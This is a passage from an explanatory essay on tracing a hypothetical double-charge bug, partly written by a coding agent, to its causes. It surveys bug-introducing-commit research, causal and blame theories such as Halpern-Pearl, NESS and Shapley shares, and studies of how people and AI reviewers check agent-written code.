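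In 22 of the 79 cases, at least one of Claude Code's three answers differed from the developers' answer. Kondo and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and decided that the agent was wrong in six. In seven, the developers had named the wrong commit. In one of those seven, the bug was in an app's Android code, but the commit they named had changed only the iOS code. The remaining nine cases had no single correct answer.

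Kondo and colleagues then corrected four of the wrong labels, dropped the nine ambiguous cases and three others they couldn't settle, and rescored the saved answers. On the remaining 67 cases, Claude Code's F1 was 0.938. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers looked hardest at the cases where the agent had disagreed with the label and did not search for alternative answers where it had agreed. The other AI methods improved on the cleaned data too, and the F1 of Risse and Böhme's method rose to 0.826.

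The higher figure also applies only to bugs with one clear origin. In four of the nine ambiguous cases, as in the shop's, an earlier commit contained a hidden flaw and a later one exposed it. Kondo and colleagues would have had good reason to drop the double charge from their dataset too.

### Introducing a defect, triggering it and failing to catch it

In those four cases, Kondo and colleagues ran the same test on several versions of the code. It passed before the later commit, failed after it and passed again once the bug was fixed. This is good evidence that the later commit triggered the failure, but it doesn't show that the defect was absent before then, because the test used only one input.

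The answer depends on which test the shop chooses. If the test simulates a payment that takes five seconds, the code passes with Dana's commit, when the timeout was still 30 seconds, and fails with Omar's. If the test simulates a payment that always takes a second longer than the timeout, the code already fails with Dana's commit. The command git bisect, which runs a test on one version after another to find the first bad one, would return Omar's commit with the first test and Dana's with the second.

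Researchers also differ over which commits should count. Shi and colleagues give the example of a commit that induced a bug by changing a configuration option and so revealing the bug in another part of the system. Omar's commit qualifies by that standard. Risse and Böhme include every commit that "caused or contributed to" the bug, which covers both Omar's and Dana's. Higo and colleagues want every commit that the failure depended on. Read literally, that also includes Lena's, because without her commit there would have been no payment call to repeat.

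A defect is therefore often traced to a single commit only because of the definition used, and a precise report would say what each commit did. Dana's commit introduced the defect and Omar's triggered it. The shop needs to know both. If it maintains several versions of its software, every version since Dana's commit needs the fix, including those that have never charged anybody twice. (Linux developers record bug-introducing commits partly for this reason.) To find the customers it owes money, the shop can start with the day Omar's change went live. Determining how much each commit contributed to the failure requires a separate test of causation.

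For a defect of omission, it helps to ask which commit made the missing code necessary. In the shop, it was the commit that put Lena's payment call inside a loop. The answer doesn't depend on how somebody later writes the fix. But finding it requires an investigator, human or AI, to understand how the payment service behaves, and the repository may not contain that information.

Sometimes no commit introduced the defect. Suppose the payment service used to recognise repeated requests without a key, then stopped. The agent's loop would have been correct when Dana committed it and would have become faulty without anybody at the shop changing the code. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) calls such cases extrinsic bugs. A tool that must return a commit will return one that didn't introduce the defect. These errors can also affect research that uses the tool's results. When the researchers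 removed extrinsic bugs from OpenStack data, the AUC of models that predict which commits are risky changed by up to 16 percentage points.

Ravi doesn't appear in any of these results. He approved the pull request without noticing the missing key, but an approval doesn't change any code, so neither git blame nor SZZ can identify it. The agent's tests, which were part of Dana's commit, didn't introduce or trigger the defect, but they failed to catch it. Omar also had a chance to catch it, since the line he edited was directly above the loop.

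## How much each contribution caused the failure

An investigation of causes can cover Ravi's approval as well as the two commits, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

The simplest way to compare the contributions is the but-for test. The shopper whose payment needed five seconds would have paid only once if the agent had included the request key, if Ravi had rejected the pull request, or if Omar had left the timeout at 30 seconds. All three contributions are therefore but-for causes.

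The shop can test part of this by rebuilding the code with the key or with the old timeout and replaying a five-second payment. No experiment will show what Ravi would have noticed if he had read the change more slowly, so that part of any causal account is an estimate.

### When either defect would have been enough

Suppose another agent had also broken the shop's nightly billing job, so that it charged every completed order again. The shopper would then find three charges on her card statement. She would still have been overcharged if the shop had repaired only the loop or only the billing job. By the but-for test, then, neither defect caused the overcharging, which can't be right because nothing else caused it.

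Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss the standard legal example of overdetermined causation, in which two people carelessly light fires that merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so a strict but-for test clears both people. This gap in the test can also affect how people behave beforehand. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, show that two people may both neglect to take care because each expects the other to be careless anyway.

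Sometimes describing the harm more exactly solves the problem. If the complaint is that the shopper paid three times, both defects are but-for causes again, because repairing either would have left her with two charges. This doesn't work for a crash, which has no such amount to specify. Suppose Camargo's enrolment program divides by zero on line 10 and again on line 20. It stops at line 10. If somebody had repaired that line, the program would have stopped at line 20, so by the but-for test line 10 did not cause the crash, even though it was the only faulty line that ran.

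### Actual causation and NESS

The crash has the same structure as a well-known example in philosophy, in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, yet hardly anyone would call his throw the cause. An account of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event, has to identify Suzy's throw as the cause of the bottle breaking and line 10 as the cause of the crash.

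The best-known formal account is by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It describes a case with variables, and with equations that give the value of one variable from the values of others. For the double charge, a single equation is enough:

double charge = key missing AND change approved AND timeout short

To ask what would have happened otherwise, an investigator sets one variable to a different value and works out the rest again. An event is then an actual cause of the failure if it meets three conditions:

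1. The event and the failure both happened.
2. Changing the event removes the failure, perhaps while the investigator holds some other variables fixed.
3. The description of the cause contains nothing superfluous. (Suzy's throwing and sneezing did not together break the bottle.)

The second condition deals with the crash. The investigator adds a variable for whether line 20 stopped the program. It didn't, so the variable is held at "no". Repairing line 10 then removes the crash, so line 10 is a cause. Line 20 isn't a cause, because the program stopped at line 10 whatever line 20 contained.

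Halpern and Pearl have changed the second condition over the years. Their 2001 and 2005 versions let the investigator imagine the billing job repaired. The failure then depends on the loop, and the same reasoning works with the two defects swapped, so each is a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under that version, the two defects together are the cause, and each is only part of it. The newer definition therefore distinguishes failures that needed both defects from failures for which either was enough. Halpern admits he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one.

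The result also depends on the model. Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one. Halpern gives the example of two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms would kill the fish. The larger polluter is a cause under every version of the definition. Under the older versions, the smaller one is a cause only if the larger could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, so the answer depends on an option that nobody took. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers this dependence a strength, because people who disagree about a cause then have to argue about which model describes the world better.

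The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test for such cases, named for the "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough for the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. For the shopper's statement with three charges, the missing key, the approval and the short timeout form one such set, and the broken billing job is enough by itself, so all four are causes. The test also works when no single contribution was either necessary or sufficient. In an example that Ferey and Dehez take from an American legal handbook, three people lean on a parked car, which rolls off a mountain, and any two of them would have been enough. Each person is a cause because each is necessary to a pair that was sufficient.

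Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, regard the but-for test as a special case of NESS that works only when there are no surplus causes. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) criticises NESS for leaving "sufficient" undefined. If a faulty line 20 counts as sufficient for a crash, it also counts as a cause of the crash, even if it never ran. To avoid that result, an investigator has to add the condition that the program reaches the line, which requires knowing how the program runs. Structural equations require the same knowledge, but the investigator has to write it down.

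### Degrees of responsibility and blame

These tests only sort events into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for a non-cause and 1/(k + 1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the contribution decisive. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters scores 1, since any of them could have changed the result alone. When the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

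The missing key, the approval and the short timeout were each decisive without any other change, so each scores 1 and the scores don't rank the contributors. If the billing job is also broken, somebody would have to repair it before the key could make a difference, so k = 1 and the missing key scores 1/2. The approval, the timeout and the billing defect also score 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their "degree of responsibility", and it would have been. The score is one divided by the smallest number of things that would have had to go differently to prevent the failure, counting the contribution being scored. This is useful to a team deciding what to repair, but it is a poor way to divide blame, because the scores don't add up to a fixed total and a winning candidate's only voter gets the same score as each of 100 voters who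 outvoted 99 others.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also depends on what people knew. It is the responsibility a person could have expected to bear, averaged over the situations they thought possible. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

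Suppose careful review catches a missing key 40% of the time. (The number is invented; how well reviewers really do is a question for studies of code review.) In 40% of the possible situations, Ravi's quick approval made the difference and scores 1. In the other 60%, he would have missed the flaw anyway and it scores 0. His degree of blame is:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

His approval scored 1 for responsibility because the alternative in that case was to refuse the change, which would certainly have stopped it, whereas the alternative here is to read the change carefully, which might not have stopped it.

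The 0.4 is also conditional on the key being missing and Omar shortening the timeout. Ravi knew neither when he approved the pull request. If he had believed that one in 20 such pull requests hides a flaw like this, and that half of those flaws ever cause harm, his blame based on those beliefs would be 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.01. Chockler and Halpern allow either figure, since the calculation can use what the person believed beforehand, should have believed, or believes afterwards. The choice of beliefs matters even more for Omar. His blame is 0 if he had read that retries were safe and saw no chance of a double charge, but close to 1 if he should have tested a slow payment first and would have seen it go through twice.

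The cost of acting better might matter as well. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) multiplies the reduction in risk by (N − extra cost)/N, where a larger N gives cost less weight. If N is four hours and a careful review would have taken Ravi one extra hour, his blame is 0.4 × 3/4, or 0.3. If the review would have taken three extra hours, his blame is 0.1. The formula doesn't determine N, so somebody has to choose it.

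Scoring people one at a time can also assign almost no blame to anyone for harm they caused together. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would not save the fish and his blame is almost zero, even though the group wiped them out. The same could happen in a team where everybody approves changes quickly because everybody else does. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first calculate the blame of the whole group, which depends on how easily its members could have coordinated, and then divide it among them.

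### Dividing the failure into shares

Ferey and Dehez divide responsibility for harm using the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation. They start by asking how much harm each possible group of contributors would have done if everyone outside the group had acted properly.

Let the harm from the double charge be 1 with all three contributions as they were. If Ravi had reviewed carefully and nothing else had changed, the expected harm would have been 0.6, because he would still have missed the flaw 60% of the time. If the agent had included the key or Omar had kept the old timeout, the harm would have been 0.

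The Shapley value calculation starts with everyone acting properly, then changes the three contributions one at a time to what they really were. It assigns each contribution the harm that its change adds. That amount depends on the order of the changes, so the Shapley value is the average over all six orders.

| Order of switching | Missing key | Approval | Short timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, approval, timeout | 0 | 0 | 1 |
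| Key, timeout, approval | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Approval, key, timeout | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Approval, timeout, key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Timeout, key, approval | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Timeout, approval, key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.433 |

A shorter calculation gives the same numbers. However carefully Ravi had read, 0.6 of the harm would still have happened, so the missing key and the timeout get 0.3 each. The remaining 0.4 required all three contributions, so each gets another 0.133. These shares add up to 1 and rank the approval below the other two contributions, which the degree of responsibility could not do. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes the trade-off: degrees of responsibility are meant to be comparable from one model to another, whereas a Shapley-type value compares the contributors within one model.

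Friedenberg and Halpern base their case for the Shapley value on three requirements. The shares must add up to the whole, they must not depend on the contributors' names, and a contributor who adds more to every group must not receive less. A theorem from 1985 shows that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

Not everyone accepts the first requirement. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a good stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. He has a point about the 0.4, because that harm needed all three contributions, and no fact about the code or the people makes a third of it Ravi's. The equal split comes from a rule that treats contributors alike when nothing in the model distinguishes them.

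### Who counts, and what they should have done

The shares change considerably with assumptions that the arithmetic can't check.

| Assumption | Missing key | Approval | Short timeout | Dana's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.433 | not counted |
| Dana's request counts separately | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The approval doesn't count | 0.5 | not counted | 0.5 | not counted |
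| Careful review catches 80% | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.367 | not counted |
| A two-second timeout was proper | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | not counted |

In the second row, Dana should have warned the agent about duplicate charges, and the agent would then have included the key. Counting her request reduces Omar's share by almost a third, although his commit is unchanged. It also raises the combined share of Dana and her agent from 0.433 to 0.6. Someone could therefore reduce the share of the person who typed the 2 by finding more contributors.

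The last row matters most in practice. If Omar did nothing wrong, his change becomes part of the background, and nearly all of his share moves to the missing key. If he did something wrong, the investigator still has to decide what he should have done instead. Suppose four seconds would have been a proper timeout. Omar then has no share of the shopper's loss from a five-second payment, which would still have gone through twice, but he has a share of the loss from a three-second payment, which would have gone through once. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, his change is a cause in both cases, because some other value, such as 30, would have prevented the harm.

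The sharing rule therefore isn't purely causal, since someone has to judge what proper conduct was before calculating a share. More advanced mathematics won't remove that judgement. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to systems whose outcomes depend on chance, but the shop would still need to decide which timeout was reasonable.

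### Omissions and later acts

A missing key is hard to find with git blame, but a causal model can easily represent one because "absent" is just one value of a variable. The difficulty is deciding which omissions to include. The payment service could have refused requests without a key, and Lena could have added one in 2022. If the model includes either omission, that omission becomes a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1. An omission left out of the model can't count as a cause, just as, in Halpern's example, a model without a variable for smoking can't identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

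Halpern describes a refinement that would shorten the list by disregarding imagined situations less normal than what really happened. Developers normally send a key when they retry a payment, so the agent's omission stays on the list. Lena's comes off, because few would have expected her to add a key to a call that ran only once. This seems sensible, but what is normal here depends partly on what a competent developer ought to do, which again brings in a standard of conduct.

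Two omissions can also each make the other seem to have no effect. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in a critique of NESS, cite the case of a mechanic who fails to repair a car's brakes and a driver who then fails to press them. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing them would have helped on its own. Suppose, similarly, that nobody at the shop had run the agent's tests. Running them would have revealed nothing, since their stand-in held no customer accounts, and better tests would have revealed nothing if nobody ran them. Under the but-for test, neither omission is a cause. On Halpern and Pearl's older definitions, each is a cause with a responsibility of 1/2, which correctly implies that the shop needs both to improve the tests and to run them.

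Omar's commit came three weeks after the others, which raises the question of whether a later act cancels the causal role of an earlier one. Wright and Puppe cite Schopenhauer, who observed that people often call the last change to complete a sufficient set "the cause", when the cause is really the whole set. An engineer who asks only what changed just before the complaints makes the same mistake. The first row of the table of orders follows the actual order of events, and it assigns the entire harm to the timeout and none to the other changes. Averaging over all the orders removes this advantage of coming first.

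Chockler and Halpern discuss a harder example from the legal scholars Hart and Honoré. One man throws a lit cigarette near a forest, and just as the fire is about to go out, another deliberately pours oil on it. Hart and Honoré count only the second man as a cause. Chockler and Halpern reply that the answer depends on whether he would have started a fire anyway. If he acted only because he saw the flames, the cigarette was a cause too. Wright and Puppe would count the cigarette as a cause and ask separately whether the later act was so unexpected that it should limit the first man's legal responsibility. Their approach suits the shop better, because Omar's change did not undo the missing key, and shortening a timeout is an ordinary thing for a developer to do.

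### Whether causal shares can settle fault

The timeout's share of 0.433 does not measure whether Omar was careless. He may have checked everything that a reasonable developer would check. Chockler and Halpern accept this limit. Their definitions deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the other courses of action open to them, both of which moral judgement seems to need. Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) likewise treats natural causation, legal responsibility and final liability as separate issues.

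One reply is to include fault explicitly in the calculation. In *How to Share Joint Liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) show how a weighted Shapley value can divide damage by both causation and degree of misconduct. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) match this method to the two steps of an American legal guide, which apportions first by causation and then by responsibility.

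In the double-charge case, the weights change how each part of the harm is split. Suppose an assessor judges the conduct behind the missing key twice as bad as Ravi's or Omar's. The 0.6 of the harm that didn't depend on Ravi then splits two to one between the key and the timeout, giving 0.4 and 0.2. The 0.4 that needed all three contributions splits two to one to one, giving 0.2 for the key, 0.1 for the timeout and 0.1 for the approval. In total, the missing key gets 0.6, the timeout 0.3 and the approval 0.1.

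This keeps the causal estimate separate from the moral one, so people can argue about each separately, but it doesn't produce the weights. The weight on the missing key has to stand for the conduct of a person or an organisation, because an agent has no fault of its own. That may be Dana, if she should have checked the agent's work against the payment service's manual, or the shop, if it never gave her time to, or perhaps the company that built the agent.

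## What a reviewer's approval shows

How much of the double charge to attribute to Ravi depends partly on the chance that careful reading would have exposed the missing request key, which nobody at the shop knows. Whether he was at fault depends on that chance and much else. The shop's only record of his review is an approval with his name and a time.

People may take such a record to mean that the reviewer looked at the change, understood it, could have caught any fault in it, and accepted the risk of letting it through. Ravi did look, and he probably understood what the loop does. Whether he could have caught the missing key depends on what he knew about payment services and how much time he had. He can't have weighed the risk of double charges if it never occurred to him, even if a contract or company policy makes approvers answerable for whatever they let through.

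### What reviewers found before agents

In the 1970s, teams inspected code in formal meetings, as Dorner, Thode and colleagues recount in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2026). Most reviewers now read changes alone on a screen when they have time.

Studies at Microsoft in the 2010s, including a well-known one by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, found that only about 14% to 15% of review comments concerned defects, though developers have long hoped that review would catch them. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that most of the problems developers fix as a result of review concern how easy the code will be to change later.

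These figures suggest that even before coding agents, a colleague's approval was largely a judgement that the code looked sensible and that others could work on it. They don't measure how many defects reviewers missed. A reviewer who finds the only defect in a change and also objects to four variable names has missed nothing, even though only 20% of the comments are about defects.

### What reviewers say and what repositories record

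Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, using matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Most respondents (61.1%) said they required more evidence for AI pull requests. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 19.4% would block a person's change and 43.9% would block an AI's. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Respondents also relied less on test coverage when reviewing AI-written changes.

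Ravi relied on the tests. The critical case for a payment retry is a slow payment, and thinking it through would have exposed the problem. The survey records what people say they do, and asking about human and AI changes side by side may encourage them to report a difference.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. No review of any kind was recorded for 61.4% of them, and another 22.7% had reviews only from AI tools, so about 84% had no recorded human review.

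| Pull requests | No recorded review | AI reviews only | A person took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, in projects that also had human pull requests | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, in those same projects | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as humans'. The low figure for agents overall therefore seems to reflect the projects they work in more than reviewers ignoring their code. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human ones. Duma and colleagues counted nearly everything else as human review, including "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks".

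A missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the change. Dana could have read all of it on her laptop before opening the pull request. A maintainer who works alone may check an agent's code, merge it and write nothing, because nobody else would read the comment. Two colleagues may go through a change on a call. Satisfied reviewers often have nothing to add. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no comments on any line of code, whether an agent or a person had written the pull request.

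Ravi's approval would look the same whether he had studied the loop for twenty minutes or clicked the button without opening the file.

### When the queue doubles

Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. In a companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman and colleagues point out that AI tools make a patch less work to produce but not necessarily less work to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes how developers decide how much attention to give a change based on its risk, its subject and how ready it looks. Dana's change was short, tidy and tested, so it would have looked ready.

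In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests. They nearly did so in April 2026, and by then each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the request, more pull requests had an automated review than a human one, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved without comment.

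But the rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the lost scrutiny had never caught much, or the company's AI reviewers made up for it. The extra defects also may not have surfaced yet. Dana's defect was harmless for three weeks, and if the shop had restored the old timeout, it would have reverted only Omar's commit.

Individual reviewers also change with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the queue was longer.

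Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation: people review less carefully after seeing many harmless changes. Part of their evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to complain about. The agents may also have improved over those seven months, which would make more approvals reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't tell justified trust from complacency.

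*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand changed lines declined both with and without detectable AI use. People may still be correcting some agents' work before they merge it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with a matched sample of as many human ones. Those by Devin and Copilot had more commits than the human ones, possibly because developers had to revise what the agents proposed, while those by Codex had fewer.

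### Experiments with AI labels

Experiments have found that labelling a change as an AI's either has no clear effect on whether reviewers accept it or makes them less likely to accept it. If reviewers had automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it properly) towards AI-written code, the label should make them more likely to accept the change.

In the largest study, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a set of changes and to accept or reject one proposed revision. The study varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the label named a human or an AI, and whether the revision was correct. The label had no statistically supported effect, though the study may have missed a small one. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code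 was complex.

An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues (2020), summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found a small bias against machines. Researchers recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they judged pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine-labelled requests less often. According to *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025), some admitted the bias and defended it by calling machine code too complex, although people had written the code they were judging. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool of a kind that predates language models, so the result may not apply to today's agents.

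*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, November 2026) reported a similar bias among students. For each of four security flaws, 79 master's students and 14 professionals compared two patches and picked the one they thought better. Language models had written all the patches. After each choice, the researchers falsely told the participant that a person had written one of the two, then offered a chance to switch. Participants switched 17.2% of the time when told that an AI had written their chosen patch and 6.5% of the time when told that a person had.

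The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, but 14 people are too few to show that professionals don't have this bias. Both patches had passed the relevant tests, so the experiment measured preference, and switching wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Knowing that an AI wrote the code may even help. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 28 students as they checked and repaired code. The students often didn't recognise AI-written code unless they were told, and they performed better when they were. But repairing code takes closer reading than most reviews do. Ravi could see the agent's name on Dana's commit, so he had whatever benefit the label gives.

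*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) points out that review experiments often use small changes from unfamiliar systems, with no real context and no contact between author and reviewer. Participants in these experiments also have no backlog and won't have to maintain the code. Despite these limits, the results give little reason to suspect that Ravi approved the loop because an AI wrote it.

### What a person could have caught

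Advice on the limits of review usually concerns size and time. *Modern Code Review*, a textbook page, says reviewers become much less effective beyond 200 to 400 lines and should stop after 60 to 90 minutes. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) adds that complex changes, such as those with several purposes, can hide vulnerabilities, and that decision fatigue impairs judgement.

Few developers have much time for review. Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers, who reported a median of about three hours a week. If Ravi had to fit forty pull requests into three hours, he had four and a half minutes for each.

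That is long enough to read Dana's loop several times, but rereading it might not help because no line looks wrong. To see the danger, Ravi had to know that a payment can succeed after a timeout and that this payment service recognises a repeat only by its key. Anyone who works on payments should know the first fact, but the rule about keys is in the service's manual, which isn't part of the pull request.

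None of these studies measured how often people catch this kind of defect, so the 40% in the causal calculation remains a guess. The rate would also differ between a payments specialist and someone who had never worked on checkout code.

### When another AI does the reviewing

Researchers have measured how often AI reviewers detect defects by running them on hundreds of old changes whose defects are now known. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built 1,000 such test cases from open-source projects. In half, a human reviewer had caught the defect before the change was merged; in the other half, people found it only afterwards. The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the defect among its top five comments in 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second.

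The second figure means an AI reviewer can catch many defects that people missed. It doesn't show that AI reviewers are better overall, since the test can't include defects nobody has found. AI reviewers did worse on larger and more mixed changes, on defects that required looking beyond the changed code, and on 800 further tests from a company's private repositories. Some trusted a misleading description of the change or failed to consider how an external library behaves, and a reviewer could easily make both mistakes on a retry around a payment service.

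AI reviewers also struggle with rules that aren't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests on five short functions, each with a planted error that only someone who knows the conventions of a trade would recognise. One calculated insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year, where the convention is to count the actual days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed. In all five reviews of an interest-rate function, the AI objected to an assumption about sorting and passed the faulty formula as correct. These tests are very small, but the missing request key is a similar problem. A model trained on a lot of payment code may well have learned that retries need a key, but not how this particular service behaves.

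Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All had passed an ordinary set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting and 45% at high. At each setting, it rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches.

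How much a reviewer's acceptance shows depends on how many patches were wrong to begin with. Suppose 167 out of 1,000 are wrong, which is about the rate for this kind of Django patch. At high effort, the reviewer accepts 76 of those and 785 of the 833 correct ones. Review therefore raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to about 91%, but it still lets nearly half the wrong patches through.

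The 45% figure may be too harsh, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter tests may have required something that wasn't in the original bug report. Shen and Zhang also work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers as a gate. Still, an AI's approval can be as perfunctory as a person's. According to the reasoning logs, Opus at low effort produced no reasoning for 18 patches and accepted all of them, including six wrong ones.

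A second review adds less if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. If two reviewers each miss 45% of defects independently, about 20% get past both, but if they miss exactly the same defects, 45% do. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews and got the same verdict every time, so asking the same model twice probably adds little. One developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues similarly worried that when an AI reviews its own work, "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

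Combining an AI reviewer with a human one can create another kind of automation bias, in which people overlook problems the AI didn't flag. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of code with planted defects. Those who received an automated review first concentrated on the places it had flagged. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time. If an AI reviewer had made two remarks about variable names in Dana's loop, Ravi might have spent his four and a half minutes on the names.

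An AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce maintainers' workload. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

An AI reviewer can't accept a risk on the organization's behalf, however good it becomes at finding defects. Someone has to decide how much review effort to pay for and whether a rejection blocks the merge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, after which a rejected change can still go ahead.

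### Careless, or given an impossible task

A missed defect is evidence of carelessness only if a reasonably careful person in the same position would probably have caught it, a standard similar to one used in law. Approving the same code could therefore be careless in one workplace and blameless in another.

Suppose Ravi is the team's payments specialist, Dana chose him for that reason, and he had a quiet morning. He should have asked what happens when a payment is slow, which would have taken a minute. If he approved the change because the tests passed, he was careless. He can't use the tests as an excuse, because the agent had written both the code and the tests, and a misunderstanding in one was likely to be in the other.

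Now suppose he normally works on the shop's product pages and had forty changes to approve before lunch. The pull request had no link to the payment service's manual, and its description said that retries were safe. He could have read every line carefully and still missed the defect, so the only basis for calling him careless would be his name on the approval. Whoever designed that queue is more accountable than he is. Jarmak's rule is to assign responsibility only where control exists, so it also rules out blaming a reviewer whose refusal Dana could have ignored.

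Ravi may instead have known that he didn't understand payments and approved the change anyway. He could not have caught the missing key, but he could have written "I can't judge the payment side" and passed the change to someone who could. His fault would be vouching for something he didn't understand. How serious that is depends on whether the shop let reviewers say no or blamed Ravi for a delay whenever he didn't approve a change.

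The reviewer may also have approved the change without reading it, when even a careful reading wouldn't have shown him the problem. That is careless, and the shop has good reason to object, but it didn't cause the double charge.

Once everybody knows where the defect is, intuition is an unreliable guide to whether Ravi should have caught it, but the shop could run a test. It could put the original pull request among a dozen harmless ones and give them to ten developers who know about as much as Ravi did and haven't heard about the incident, with the same time he had. If eight of them ask about duplicate charges, he should have asked too. If only one does, the shop was relying on a check that hardly anyone in his position could have carried out.

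## Who must answer for approved AI code

If hardly anyone in Ravi's position could have caught the missing request key, he wasn't careless. But somebody still has to explain to the shop's customers why they paid twice and make sure the double charges stop.

That duty is accountability. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum (summarised in Farrag and Saber, *Where Accountability Lives*, 2026). The actor owes the forum an explanation. The forum, which could be a manager, a court or the maintainers of an open-source project, can judge it and impose consequences.

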